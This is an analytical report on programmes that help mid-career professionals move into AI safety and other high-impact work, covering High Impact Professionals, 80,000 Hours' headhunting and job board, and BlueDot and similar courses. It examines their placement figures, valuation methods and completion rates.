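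Coefficient Giving received 474 applications in 2026 from organisations that help people into careers with more social impact, and awarded about $13.1 million to 28 of them. According to its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), applicants varied widely in how they monitored their results, and the funder may set clearer standards.

The best test of a single advising call comes from animal advocacy rather than AI safety. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people into that field, ran a randomised trial of calls lasting about an hour. It invited 68 of 134 applicants to a call, of whom 62 took part, and turned down the rest. Six months after they had applied, it asked both groups about their careers. Its *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports no significant difference in career plans, though other measures looked more promising. Fewer people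 in the uninvited group completed the follow-up survey, so the respondents in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Rethink Priorities, a research group, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant.

Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn, which avoids missing answers and answers meant to please an adviser. It thought the results were promising, but it checked only 7.5 to 13 months after people had applied, too soon for most to have carried out a new plan. The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. If 10% of the uninvited group had changed jobs, nearly 30% of the invited group would have had to do so for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An hour's conversation is unlikely to have so large an effect, so the lack of a clear result is weak evidence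 against advising.

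## How does a six-week career programme for experienced professionals work?

High Impact Professionals (HIP) puts experienced professionals into small online groups for six weeks. Each person chooses a direction, writes a plan and starts carrying it out. The programme is free and covers several causes, including AI safety. By September 2026, HIP knew that 97 of its 569 participants had moved into what it calls high-impact careers. Its notices do not include a separate figure for AI safety.

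HIP designed its six-week Impact Accelerator Program for problems that one or two advising calls rarely solve. HIP's executive director, Nina Friedrich, lists isolation, lack of time and structure, uncertainty about the options, fading motivation and trouble finding a concrete next step. A weekly group can help with most of these, partly because members notice when someone has made no progress since the last meeting.

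### Who gets in

High Impact Professionals (HIP) looks for mid-career and senior people who do not yet work at a high-impact organisation and have thought about how to do the most good. It treats these criteria as guidelines and encourages people who are unsure whether they qualify to apply. Until autumn 2025, HIP also wanted people who had not "yet taken many significant steps" towards a new career, but the 2026 notices leave out this criterion. The change may raise the placement rate, since people who have already taken a course and applied for jobs are closer to changing careers.

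The notices give no acceptance rate. When High Impact Professionals (2026) advertised for a recruitment manager, it described choosing participants as the step that limits how many people it can help.

Friedrich (2025), in *Learnings from running programs for busy people (MCF 2025 memo)*, justifies strict selection with the theory that if HIP let weaker people in, they would probably stay and the strongest participants would leave. Experienced professionals come partly to meet impressive peers, and the most common comment after the first week is about how capable the others are.

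The theory is plausible, and few participants drop out. *Claudifying program operations at HIP* reports a drop-out rate of 1.5% in 2025, or about three people. But the programme selects strictly, so this rate can't show what would happen if selection were looser.

### What happens in the six weeks

Each week, participants spend two to three hours working alone through a workbook of readings and exercises, and an hour and a half in a group session. This adds up to 21 to 27 hours over the six weeks, about half as long as a twelve-week course at four hours a week. HIP also offers a free public version of the workbook on its website.

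In the first week, participants see the plan for all six weeks and talk to each other in pairs. They also get slides with everyone's short biography and goals. They can keep their jobs while doing the first tasks, which are small but visible to other people, such as adding a mission statement to a LinkedIn profile or writing to someone at an organisation they admire.

From the second week, the groups hold what HIP calls mastermind sessions. One person describes their biggest obstacle or uncertainty, and the others suggest ways around it. Nadia, the hypothetical security engineer, might explain that she can't tell whether an AI company would value her experience at a bank. One participant might know a security engineer at such a company, and another might point out that her draft CV leaves out the attacks she has stopped. She could then contact the engineer and revise her CV before the next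 session.

The programme covers possible careers, then a written action plan, then the first steps of that plan. *High Impact Professionals' Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (2023) gives a tentative schedule for the first round, the only week-by-week division in HIP's notices. The schedule set aside two weeks for the principles of effective altruism, two for career options and two for participants' own obstacles. Later rounds spend more time on planning and action.

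Each week, participants get a message prompting them to book a one-to-one call with someone else in the programme. Optional sessions cover subjects such as networking and what recruiters want. Friedrich makes each week build on the one before, so that missing a session is "more painful", and tries to make every 15 minutes worth a busy person's time.

Friedrich also encourages participants to pledge part of their income to charity. Most job changes happen months after the programme ends, whereas people can decide to donate straight away.

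Each group meets twice more after the six weeks, and HIP then holds monthly sessions for alumni. To track job changes, HIP follows up with the groups after one and two months, surveys them at six months and then sends a reminder every six months (High Impact Professionals, 2025). This schedule suits experienced people, who may need a long time to find a senior role and work out their notice.

The programme teaches career planning rather than AI safety, which other courses cover. Nadia has already chosen AI security, so she would probably get less from the weeks on career options than a lawyer choosing between AI policy and global health.

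### How many participants changed careers

HIP has published a new count with most application rounds. All but one of the rows below are cumulative, so the same people appear in several of them.

| Date of count | People counted | Moved into "high-impact" careers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 49 (rounds 1–2) | 16 | 33% |
| Late 2024 | 95 (rounds 1–3) | 26 | 27% |
| Spring 2025 | 143 (rounds 1–4) | 38 | 27% |
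| September 2025 | 284 (rounds 1–6) | 55 | 19% |
| September 2025 | 130 (2024 participants only) | 43 | 33% |
| Early 2026 | 359 (rounds 1–7) | 76 | 21% |
| Spring 2026 | 359 (rounds 1–7) | 79 | 22% |
| By September 2026 | 569 (rounds 1–9) | 97 | 17% |

Much of the variation comes from how long participants had had to find a job. In September 2025, High Impact Professionals reported that 43 of the 130 people who took part in 2024 had moved, or about 33%. It had also credited the 2023 pilot with five moves, so at most seven of the 55 moves came from the 141 people in the first two rounds of 2025, a rate of no more than 5%. One of those rounds had ended only in July.

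The latest figure has the same problem. According to *High Impact Professionals' Applications open for the Impact Accelerator Program*, the 569 participants include everyone from the first nine rounds, the ninth of which ended on 23 August 2026. About 210 of them joined in 2026. Even if all 97 moves came from the first seven rounds, the rate for those rounds would be 27%.

Time since the programme doesn't seem to fully explain the lower rate. If HIP still counts all 48 earlier moves, at most 49 of the 216 people who took part in 2025 had moved by September 2026, or 23%. They had finished the programme about 9 to 18 months earlier, much like the 2024 participants when HIP reported 33% for them. The average round had also grown from about 40 people to 72. HIP may have admitted weaker candidates, counted more strictly or heard about fewer moves, or jobs may have become harder to get. HIP's published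 figures don't show which, but the rate for someone applying now is probably nearer 20 to 25% than 33%.

In its summary of 2025, High Impact Professionals (HIP) also reported correcting its figures to remove a small number of career changes that did not happen, so it must have counted some moves before people had started the new role. HIP deserves credit for disclosing this, and the correction is a good reason to trust its later counts a little more.

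High Impact Professionals (HIP) also changed its figures for 2024. An earlier summary listed 122 participants and 36 career changes, though the career changes were apparently counted across all its programmes. HIP later reported 130 participants and 43 career changes. The later count includes people who changed careers afterwards, but HIP did not explain the eight extra participants.

The placement rate probably depends little on whether all 359 people in the first seven rounds finished. If the 2025 drop-out rate applied to all seven rounds, 359 finishers would mean about 364 starters, and counting starters instead would change the placement rate by less than half a percentage point. The difference could be larger if HIP counts people as finishers when they miss several sessions without formally leaving.

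Participants' plans to change careers are much weaker evidence of a programme's success than actual career changes. After its pilot of about 20 people, High Impact Professionals (HIP) reported that several had changed careers and that nearly all planned to do so within about six months. Late in 2024, it credited that round with five career changes. HIP now describes 215 people as "taking concrete actions" towards a high-impact career, but this includes volunteering, so the figure should not be read as a count of career changes.

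### How many of the moves were into AI safety?

HIP's application notices and its summary of the 2025 report give no breakdown by cause. The employers they name include MATS, which works in AI safety, but also the Malaria Consortium and GiveWell, which recommends global health charities.

Some alumni start their own organisations instead of joining one. Friedrich, Wasteson Wallén and MacLean (2026) report in *Announcing the IAP Entrepreneurship Track* that alumni had founded 15 organisations in fields including AI safety, global health, animal welfare and alternative proteins. The list includes seven companies whose founders intend to give away much of what they earn. Running such a company could do a lot of good, but it would not normally count as an AI safety role.

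In 2024, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda commented on the crowdfunding page *High Impact Professionals' Impact Accelerator Program* that he found 16 moves among 49 people extremely impressive, but was unsure whether he would agree with High Impact Professionals' definition of "high-impact". Friedrich offered to discuss the definition but did not give one on the page.

HIP has published one fairly detailed AI safety case. A participant who had left the field for three years to focus on meditation joined the programme and regained the motivation to look for work. They then became a contractor for Utah's Office of AI Policy, working on risk forecasting and scenario planning, and later co-founded Eleos AI, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems (High Impact Professionals, 2024). The participant called HIP's support pivotal, and the programme may well have made the difference. But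 this person was returning to AI safety, so the case is weak evidence of how well the programme works for newcomers.

If a third of the 97 moves were into AI safety, about 32 people would have entered the field, or 6% of all participants. The share could easily be half or twice that.

### How HIP puts a value on a career change

HIP also estimates the value of each career change in dollars. As High Impact Professionals describes the method, staff estimate how much good the role does in a year, apply two adjustments and add up the result over two and a half years:

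value credited to HIP = yearly value of the role × individual adjustment × programme adjustment × years (at most 2.5)

If a contract is shorter than two and a half years, HIP uses its actual length. It counts no benefits after that, which is cautious for people who might stay in the field for decades.

The description does not define the adjustments precisely. Presumably, the individual adjustment reflects how much more this person achieves than whoever would otherwise have done the job, and the programme adjustment reflects the extent to which HIP caused the move.

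Suppose a lawyer finishes the programme and joins an AI policy organisation in a role worth $100,000 a year. The employer's second choice would have achieved half as much, so the individual adjustment is 0.5. There was a 70% chance that the lawyer would have made the same move without the programme, so the programme adjustment is 0.3. HIP would credit itself with:

$100,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 2.5 = $37,500

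Both adjustments are guesses, and other reasonable guesses give very different answers for the same lawyer in the same job:

| | Programme adjustment 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual adjustment 0.2** | $5,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| **0.5** | $12,500 | $37,500 | $75,000 |
| **0.8** | $20,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |

The highest value is 24 times the lowest. The estimate of the role's yearly value adds more uncertainty, because nobody can observe how much good a policy researcher does in a year. If HIP doubled that estimate, every figure in the table would double. HIP calls measuring career changes a hard problem and has asked other organisations to share their methods.

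The programme adjustment can also account for someone changing careers sooner because of the programme. If the lawyer would have taken the same job six months later without HIP, HIP brought forward half a year of work, worth $25,000 with an individual adjustment of 0.5. Applying a programme adjustment of 0.2 to the full two and a half years gives the same value.

Tony Gao, a donor on the crowdfunding page, argued for a low individual adjustment, suspecting that more people wanted high-impact jobs than there were jobs available. If so, the programme would add to an existing surplus of candidates. Friedrich replied that employers still struggle to find exceptional senior candidates and that the best candidate is often much better than the next. She said participants can also found organisations, advise others or join boards. The evidence on AI safety hiring mostly supports Friedrich on senior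 roles outside research, but Gao's objection is stronger for research vacancies.

### What lies behind the $2.5 million

For 2025, High Impact Professionals estimates that it supported more than 50 career changes and about 70 new giving pledges. It values its counterfactual impact at $2.5 million, or 16.2 times its costs.

Dividing the two gives costs of about $154,000. Friedrich wrote in September 2025 that pledges made up roughly 10% of HIP's impact. If that held for the whole year, the career changes were worth about $2.25 million, or up to $45,000 each.

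HIP may have reached $45,000 by discounting heavily, since that is 18% of the full value of a $100,000-a-year role over two and a half years. It could also have reached that figure by valuing the role at $300,000 a year and crediting itself with 6%. The summary gives neither the average value of a role nor the adjustments, so readers can't judge whether the estimate is reasonable.

A donor who values all of HIP's causes can be fairly confident that the programme is worth funding, even without believing the multiplier of 16.2. If the career changes were worth a quarter of HIP's estimate, the multiplier would fall to about 5. If they were worth a tenth, it would be about 3, with the pledges providing more than half of the benefit. A donor who cares only about AI safety would have to exclude most of the pledges and an unknown share of the career changes from this calculation.

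HIP's costs probably exclude the time of participants and of the volunteers who led the groups. The 216 participants in 2025 spent a total of roughly 4,500 to 5,800 hours on the programme. At $50 an hour, their time alone would be worth more than HIP's entire spending.

### How HIP runs the programme so cheaply

In 2024 and 2025, HIP had the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff, and volunteers led almost all the groups. Its 2025 spending comes to about $3,000 for each known career change in any cause area, whether or not HIP led to the change. BlueDot Impact's average Career Transition Grant is about twenty times that amount.

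Late in 2024, High Impact Professionals had only enough money to last until February 2025, and it asked for at least $136,000 to run for another year. With $191,000, it could hire a programme director after six months and hoped to support 50 career changes instead of 35. Its crowdfunding page had raised $978 of its $30,000 goal. Earlier funding had come from Coefficient Giving, Charity Entrepreneurship and EA Funds, which makes grants to effective altruism projects. Another grant from Coefficient Giving later extended the organisation's funding by two years.

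By autumn 2026, High Impact Professionals (HIP) had five staff and planned to grow to around 14 within two years and support hundreds of career changes a year. If 14 people earned $80,000 on average, their pay alone would be $1.1 million. HIP would then need about 360 career changes a year to keep the cost of each near $3,000. With a placement rate of 22%, it would have to admit more than 1,600 people a year, compared with about 210 in the first two rounds of 2026. Finding that many strong participants would be difficult because selection already limits the programme.

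### The self-guided version

A programme without groups or selection could grow much faster. In 2025, HIP tested one called the Career Impact Track, in which people work through the workbook at home. HIP pairs them with someone who checks on their progress and sends them a weekly reminder.

High Impact Professionals (HIP) reported that the pilot had led to 11 giving pledges but no confirmed career changes by September 2025. It was too early to call the pilot a failure, because it had run alongside that summer's main programme, and hardly any of the main programme's 2025 participants had changed careers by then either. In its summary of 2025, HIP describes the track as easier to expand than the main programme but gives no later count of career changes.

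HIP still seems interested in the idea. In autumn 2026 it was looking for someone to launch new programmes, and the first could be a self-guided one open to anyone. A one-year count from the pilot would roughly show how much the weekly groups add to the workbook, though people who join a group may already be more committed.

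## How do talent directories and headhunters match professionals to vacancies?

An experienced professional who has chosen a type of role still has to be noticed by someone who is hiring. Employers start the search when they use a directory or a headhunter, whereas on a job board candidates search through vacancies that the board's staff have selected as worth applying for.

| | What the candidate does | What the employer does |
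|---|---|---|
| Directory (High Impact Professionals) | Fills in a profile and agrees to share it | Filters the profiles and contacts people |
| Headhunting (80,000 Hours) | Adds their details to a database | Describes the role, comments on the list and contacts people |
| Job board (80,000 Hours) | Looks through vacancies and applies | Advertises the job publicly and screens applicants |

Nadia, the security engineer at a bank, can complete a directory profile or a database entry in one evening. After that she can only wait, and an employer may never get in touch.

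### HIP's Talent Directory

High Impact Professionals opened its talent directory in April 2023 with about 600 people. *Talent Directory for EA Hiring Managers/Recruiters and Job Seekers* (High Impact Professionals, 2023) described profiles that listed a person's years of experience, how many staff and how much money they had managed, the causes that interested them and when they were available. High Impact Professionals reported that the directory had more than 3,000 people and 194 recruiting organisations by the end of 2024, and more than 4,500 people and 290 organisations a year later.

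An employer requests recruiter access, which shows more profiles than the public version, then filters them and writes to anyone who looks suitable. Employers who need a research manager or a head of operations can search for people who have managed staff in any field. But they can also filter by familiarity with effective altruism, which could disadvantage newcomers. Nadia has led a team for years, but a search for people who know the movement well would exclude her.

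High Impact Professionals had confirmed 22 hires through the directory by September 2025, when it held just over 4,000 profiles. That is about one hire for every 180 profiles. Even if a different employer made each hire, about nine in ten of the organisations with access had no confirmed hire.

HIP's count of 22 hires is a minimum, as was its earlier count of 12 for 2024. Interviews and job offers happen outside the directory, so HIP learns of a hire only when someone reports it, often months or years later. HIP does not say how many of the 22 went into AI safety.

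HIP could find some of the missing hires by looking up the current jobs of the people in its 4,500 profiles and asking those who have moved how they found the job. Kairos, which runs AI safety training programmes, recently did a similar search for its past participants, using an AI agent and then checking each result by hand.

### Sharing final-round candidates

When an employer rejects a finalist, it can send them a private link to the directory. Candidates who sign up through the link appear as a "Top Candidate", a label other recruiters can filter by. Candidates decide whether to join, so the first employer hands over no personal data. Some employers have added the link to the email they send to rejected finalists.

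This should suit AI safety employers, who have little time to assess strangers. Someone who came second for a head of operations job has already passed work tests and interviews that a small organisation would struggle to repeat.

By September 2025, more than 200 people from about 40 organisations had joined in this way, but High Impact Professionals (HIP) had not heard of any resulting hires. Most of the 200 had joined only that year, and many employers did not know the option existed. Most of those who joined earlier came from Charity Entrepreneurship, so probably few of them had been finalists for an AI safety job. HIP's summary of 2025 mentions early evidence of hires and fellowships but gives no number.

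Outside the directory, sharing candidates can be laborious even when they have all agreed to it. Singh (2026), in *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, describes recruiting for a project called Frame by finding a contact at each training organisation, asking for its list, searching the spreadsheet by hand and exporting the suitable candidates. Kairos is building a shared database, Talent Commons, to replace this process. It will hold information about programme participants and job applicants, who can see everything in their profile, add to it or opt out. A few organisations in the United States are testing it. If it works, a professional who narrowly misses a place on one programme could hear from another without applying again.

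### How 80,000 Hours runs a search

80,000 Hours first offered headhunting from 2018 to January 2021. It stopped because early data suggested that its advising calls did more good for the money, then started again in 2023, when it knew more candidates and the number of AI safety jobs had grown. In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours explained that it sent the hiring manager a list of people who might fit and, unlike a traditional headhunter, left the manager to assess them and persuade them to take the job.

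In 2023 it ran 98 searches and sent 1,416 leads, about 14 per search. In 2024 it ran 129 searches and sent 3,960 leads, about 31 per search. Longer lists give an employer more choice but leave a busy manager with more profiles to read.

Each search used to take staff two to five hours. In late April 2025, 80,000 Hours introduced an automated version. The manager filled in a form, a language model produced a list, and a staff member spent about five minutes checking it. The team delivered 100 searches that quarter, more than double its previous record of 47. It did not know how the automated lists compared with the ones staff had made.

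By the end of the year, 80,000 Hours had moved its effort from improving fully automated searches to improving human searches assisted by AI, because it thought a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones. It also expected to use what it learned from these searches to improve the automated tool. It has not published a comparison of how often each kind of search led to a hire, so the change rests on its staff's judgement.

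80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, a job advertisement from summer 2026, describes the current process. A headhunter talks to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes, or reads their comments on a first list. The headhunter then uses the AI model Claude to write criteria for judging candidates, reviews the 100 to 300 highest scorers and sends on the best. This takes two to five hours, as it did before automation, but the AI system now searches more than 16,000 people first.

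The service handled 187 searches for 79 organisations in the second quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2024, according to Lucia De Santis of 80,000 Hours. Hiring managers contacted suggested candidates over 2,000 times, or about 11 times per search, up from about six in the previous quarter, as estimated from the growth rates 80,000 Hours gives.

### How often a search leads to a hire

Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches.

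This rate is probably too low, because many of the searches were recent. There were 227 in 2023 and 2024 combined, and 264 in 2025. Based on the quarterly records, at most 147 of the 2025 searches took place by the end of June, so nearly a quarter of all the searches apparently happened in the summer, shortly before 80,000 Hours published its figures. Few employers fill a senior job that fast. If all 24 placements came from the 227 older searches, the rate for those would be 11%. Even then, 80,000 Hours would have sent more than 220 leads for each placement that it knew of.

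For 2025, 80,000 Hours reported 15 cases in which someone took a role that "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled". In each case, the person had not applied by another route and the employer was not otherwise considering them, which is good evidence that the search brought the two together.

But the test does not show that the job would have stayed empty, since the company could have hired someone else, perhaps someone equally good. Nadia might also have seen the advertisement a week later and applied. And the test would count a researcher who moved between AI safety organisations the same as an engineer who left a bank, although only the engineer would be new to the field.

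De Santis gives a newer total of more than 40 people placed since the start of 2025. 80,000 Hours ran at least 575 searches in that time, so the rate is around 7% or a little lower, and it will rise as employers fill the latest vacancies. She does not say whether all of them pass the test 80,000 Hours applied to the 15, and the total may include opportunities other than jobs.

80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, another advertisement from summer 2026, estimates a one in six chance that the person an employer hires was on the list it received. This is much higher than 7%, partly because some people on the list would have applied anyway or were already known to the employer.

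According to the same advertisement, about half of the people whom employers eventually hired had never been in the database, and for the highest-priority searches it was closer to two-thirds. If half of the hires were in the database and a sixth were on the list, the headhunters picked out only about one in three of the hires they could have found. 80,000 Hours explains that it often knows too little about a person's experience, strengths or interests to see that they would fit.

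If Nadia's CV gives only her job title and employer, a headhunter may not realise that she has led responses to serious attacks, or that she would accept a less senior post. She should include both in her profile, and update it if she becomes willing to move to another city.

### The 80,000 Hours job board

The job board published 5,498 vacancies in 2024, and users clicked on them about 960,000 times, or about 175 times per vacancy. Its staff select only from publicly advertised jobs. According to 80,000 Hours, a job qualifies if it helps with an important global problem or builds skills, connections and credentials for doing so later. Someone who finds work through the board may therefore have taken a useful preparatory job rather than an AI safety role.

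80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, or about one for every 39 vacancies. It thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times as high, because people report them late or not at all.

80,000 Hours later surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and learned of about 181 more placements. Some of these may have happened in earlier years, so 181 is not an annual total. The board's placements also include fellowships, contract work, volunteering and scholarships.

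Only 45 of the 91 organisations gave usable answers about where their best candidates came from. Among these, about 20.8% of top candidates had applied through the board. That is a large share for one free service, but some of these candidates would have found the vacancy elsewhere, and the organisations that could answer may be the ones that use the board most.

Employers also received more weak applications through the board than in 2024. Their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10, so they apparently still found the good candidates worth the extra reading. Interest in the field has kept growing since then. Kairos received 6,000 applications for the latest round of SPAR, its research training programme, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and found that strong applications grew more slowly than weak ones. If the same is happening on the job board, experienced applicants now have to stand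 out among more applications, and employers have more reason to rely on referrals and headhunters.

### What the totals hide about experienced professionals

None of these placement figures is specific to mid-career people. HIP's directory is for professionals, but HIP does not say how much experience the 22 had. The 80,000 Hours totals could include recent graduates as well as people with 20 years of experience.

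The three services probably suit people at different career stages. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found that most of the AI jobs on its board were for people with one to nine years of experience. Fewer were for senior people, perhaps because employers fill many of those jobs privately. Someone with seven years of experience can therefore find plenty to apply for on the board, but someone with 20 years is more likely to need a headhunter, a directory or a personal contact.

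The totals also don't show where people worked before. Suppose half of the 24 people placed by headhunting had five or more years of experience, and half of those already worked in AI safety. Only six experienced newcomers would have entered the field through nearly 500 searches. If almost all 24 came from other industries, headhunting would look much more useful to someone like Nadia. 80,000 Hours could settle this by publishing each person's years of experience and type of previous employer, which it could probably take from their CVs.

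## What do part-time courses involve, and who finishes them?

An experienced professional can take an AI safety course for free, in 25 to 40 hours, without leaving their job. In the large introductory courses that have published figures, about half to two-thirds of participants finished. In a smaller, harder course in Australia, 19 of 21 people finished. Apparently no provider publishes a completion rate for mid-career people.

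### BlueDot's three AI safety courses

BlueDot Impact offers three AI safety courses and one on biosecurity, all free and online. People can take a course over five or six weeks or in a single intensive week.

| Course | Total time | Part-time version | Knowledge needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 hours | 5 weeks, 5 hours a week | Nothing specific |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 hours | 6 weeks, 5 hours a week | The basics of training a language model |
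| Frontier AI Governance | 40 hours | 6 weeks, 6–7 hours a week | Some familiarity with AI's abilities and risks |

Most people start with AGI Strategy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.) The course covers what drives progress in AI, how AI could cause a catastrophe and what might prevent one. According to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the course is partly for experts in policy, security, operations or engineering who want to redirect their skills. BlueDot requires no particular background, but it wants people who have already read about the subject and intend to act.

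The technical course surveys the main areas of safety research, including how developers train models on human feedback, how researchers try to work out what happens inside a model (interpretability), and how a company might safely use a model it does not trust (AI control). Participants should already know roughly how a language model learns from data, and BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* recommends a two-hour introductory course for anyone who doesn't. A software engineer can therefore take the course without having worked in machine learning.

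Reading and discussion won't teach that engineer to run experiments on AI models. For practical work, BlueDot Impact has a separate 30-hour Project Sprint, which requires coding experience and includes weekly mentoring from an expert. AGI Strategy, the technical course and the sprint would together take 85 hours, or 17 weeks at five hours a week.

The governance course requires neither a technical background nor an earlier BlueDot course. Participants first write briefings and practise judging claims about the most advanced models, including claims in developers' own safety documents. They then map who has power over AI development, compare proposals for governing it and argue against their own positions. Later they discuss disputed questions, such as whether to slow AI development and how to treat powerful models that anyone can download. BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point* shows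 that three of these lessons were still unfinished in May 2026. Many of the examples come from the United States, so a civil servant elsewhere may need another source to learn how their own government handles AI.

These courses differ from professional certificates in corporate AI compliance, which teach people to apply privacy and AI laws inside a company, document its systems and write rules for its staff. The certificates suit jobs in legal, privacy and risk departments, where the main purpose is usually to keep the employer within the law. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* explicitly excludes compliance and companies' internal rules on using AI. A lawyer who wants to help write AI legislation would get more from that course. Someone hoping to audit AI companies might want both kinds of training.

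### What happens in a week

In the third week of AGI Strategy, participants study how AI could cause harm. Nadia, the hypothetical security engineer, would spend 55 minutes mapping the possible threats and 35 minutes deciding which matter most. She would then choose one of four topics to study in more detail: concentration of power, people's gradual loss of influence, pandemics or the collapse of critical infrastructure. BlueDot Impact's *Start Contributing* allows 45 to 85 minutes for each topic. If Nadia chose infrastructure, which is closest to her job, her preparation would take just under three hours, including written exercises.

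Later that week, she would join about eight other participants on Zoom for a two-hour session led by an AI safety expert. Some of the time goes on structured activities. Jones reviewed the 2024 version of the technical course, then called AI Alignment, for BlueDot in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024). Participants liked an exercise in which they taught topics to each other, and they valued the discussions for meeting people and for making them do the reading.

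In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer describes the same benefits. The discussions brought out disagreements within the field, and the weekly schedule kept the engineer studying during a busy period, which working alone rarely did. The interpretability unit also led the engineer to start a project on the subject.

In the last week of AGI Strategy, participants write a personal action plan. Nadia might plan to talk to three security engineers at AI companies, apply for the technical course and publish a short analysis by a set date. BlueDot provides a template that takes ten minutes to read. High Impact Professionals spends several weeks of its programme on planning and first steps, so someone who already understands AI risk but can't decide what to do would probably get more help there.

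People outside technology can also find the strategy course useful. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course*, someone who works on science and innovation in Nigeria particularly appreciated its attention to incentives, coordination failures and institutional capacity.

### Other courses for people with jobs

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches the practical skills that BlueDot's reading courses leave out. Its first round met in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays in 2025, from 9.30 am to 5 pm. Participants programmed in pairs, using material from a full-time course called ARENA, and spent the last three weeks on a project. According to TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, they also studied for nearly three and a half hours a week until the project began. The course therefore took about 140 hours, more than three times as long as BlueDot's longest.

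TARA has since grown. Kyriacos reported in *yanni kyriacos's quick takes* that it accepted about 75 people across six cities in Asia and Australia for its first round of 2026. TARA then took applications for a second round until 26 July and was considering twelve cities, from Auckland to Delhi.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, has a broader course with its own textbook. *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* presents AI safety as more than a machine-learning problem, and the syllabus includes safety engineering, ethics, game theory and international governance. Participants spend the last four weeks on projects. The topics listed in the center's *Featured Projects* range from attacks on AI agents to China's computing capacity.

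The Center for AI Safety specifically sought academics and professionals in political science and international relations for a course round that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. The round took about five hours a week (Edson, *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*), or roughly 65 hours in all. In May 2026 the course website still had a link to join, but it is unclear whether another round has started.

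Local groups often run eight-week introductory courses with free materials from larger organisations. In Dubai, for example, AI Safety UAE's Literacy Working Group planned Saturday discussions for at most ten people. AI Safety Collab has helped many such groups, including one in Germany, by supplying a curriculum and training discussion leaders. But by November 2026, its website was advertising the Better Futures Fellowship, which is about making the future go well if humanity survives. People who want an AI safety course from this network may need to check whether a local group still offers one.

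Some courses are only for people in government and policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has offered a programme for US government staff and think-tank researchers of varying seniority. *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government* advertises a five-week series for local officials, adapted from BlueDot's course, with 90-minute sessions and two hours of preparation. The series connects AI to decisions officials already make, such as how to budget if many office workers lose their jobs.

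People who already have relevant skills can skip the introductory courses and join a part-time research project. SPAR pairs them with a professional in the field for three months, and they choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* is open to people from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, provided they have a relevant technical or policy background. At five hours a week, a SPAR project takes about as much time as the Center for AI Safety's course and produces research to show an employer. However, SPAR is probably much harder to get into, given how many people apply.

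### Who applies and who gets in

In 2022, BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for its alignment course and offered places to 342 people (76%), only 18 of whom already worked on AI safety. BlueDot later calculated its results as a share of all 342, but it did not reliably record attendance that year, so nobody knows how many took the course. Elsewhere, BlueDot reports 400 participants for 2022, which is hard to reconcile with 342 offers.

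For the March 2024 alignment course, BlueDot chose people mainly on their answers to three open questions, with a slight preference for professionals and against school pupils. The number of discussion leaders limited the number of places. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found large differences in acceptance rates depending on how applicants had heard about the course:

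| Where applicants heard about the course | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk | 63% |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% |
| Rational Animations, a YouTube channel | 15% |
| LinkedIn advertisements | 14% |

Jones thought that people who came through LessWrong and 80,000 Hours had probably given more thought to how they could contribute. An experienced lawyer or engineer who finds the course through an advertisement can also think this through before applying. When BlueDot was unsure about an applicant who later did well, the main problem was usually that they had been vague about how they would contribute. The strong participants whose applications Jones reviewed had all written clearly and answered the questions directly.

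About 60% of the people BlueDot accepted had applied on someone's recommendation. This probably puts experienced professionals at a disadvantage if they know nobody in the field. BlueDot can reach them through advertising, but for the June 2024 course, LinkedIn advertisements cost £228 per person accepted and Twitter advertisements cost £345. By comparison, the entire 2022 course cost about £440 per student.

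A rejection from BlueDot is weak evidence that someone is unsuited to AI safety. Jones later looked up a few rejected applicants and found that some were seriously trying to enter the field or already worked in it. Rejected applicants can still read most of the material on their own or try a local group. AIS Collab Germany, the German branch of AI Safety Collab, accepted 82 of 83 applicants in summer 2024. TARA accepted 21 of 46.

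BlueDot says that recent AGI Strategy groups have included people from policy, engineering, law, medicine, operations and academia. TARA's first participants ranged from full-time software engineers to master's students and academics. Neither programme says how many people came from each background, so the share of applicants or participants who were mid-career professionals cannot be calculated.

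### How many people finish

The completion rate depends heavily on what counts as finishing. BlueDot Impact's March 2024 course had 12 sessions, according to its session plans: an introductory meeting, seven sessions on the subject and four on projects. On average, 17% of participants dropped out, so the completion rate would be 83% if everyone else counted as finishing. But only 71% attended session 8, 36% submitted a project and 30% missed at most one session.

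BlueDot used a different rule, awarding certificates to participants who either attended almost all of the subject sessions, or attended most of them and submitted a project of at least moderate quality (Jones, 2024, *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*). Someone could therefore earn a certificate without doing a project. Jones does not report how many people received certificates.

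Other courses set their own conditions. GovAI let people list its programme on their CVs only if they had attended 9 of 12 sessions, written a short memo or opinion article and passed an interview. The table gives the published completion rates for AI safety courses open to people with jobs.

| Course | People counted | What counted as finishing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot alignment, February 2023 | Participants | Submitted a project | 17% |
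| BlueDot alignment, March 2024 | Participants | Submitted a project | 36% |
| BlueDot alignment, June 2024 | Participants | Submitted a project | 50% |
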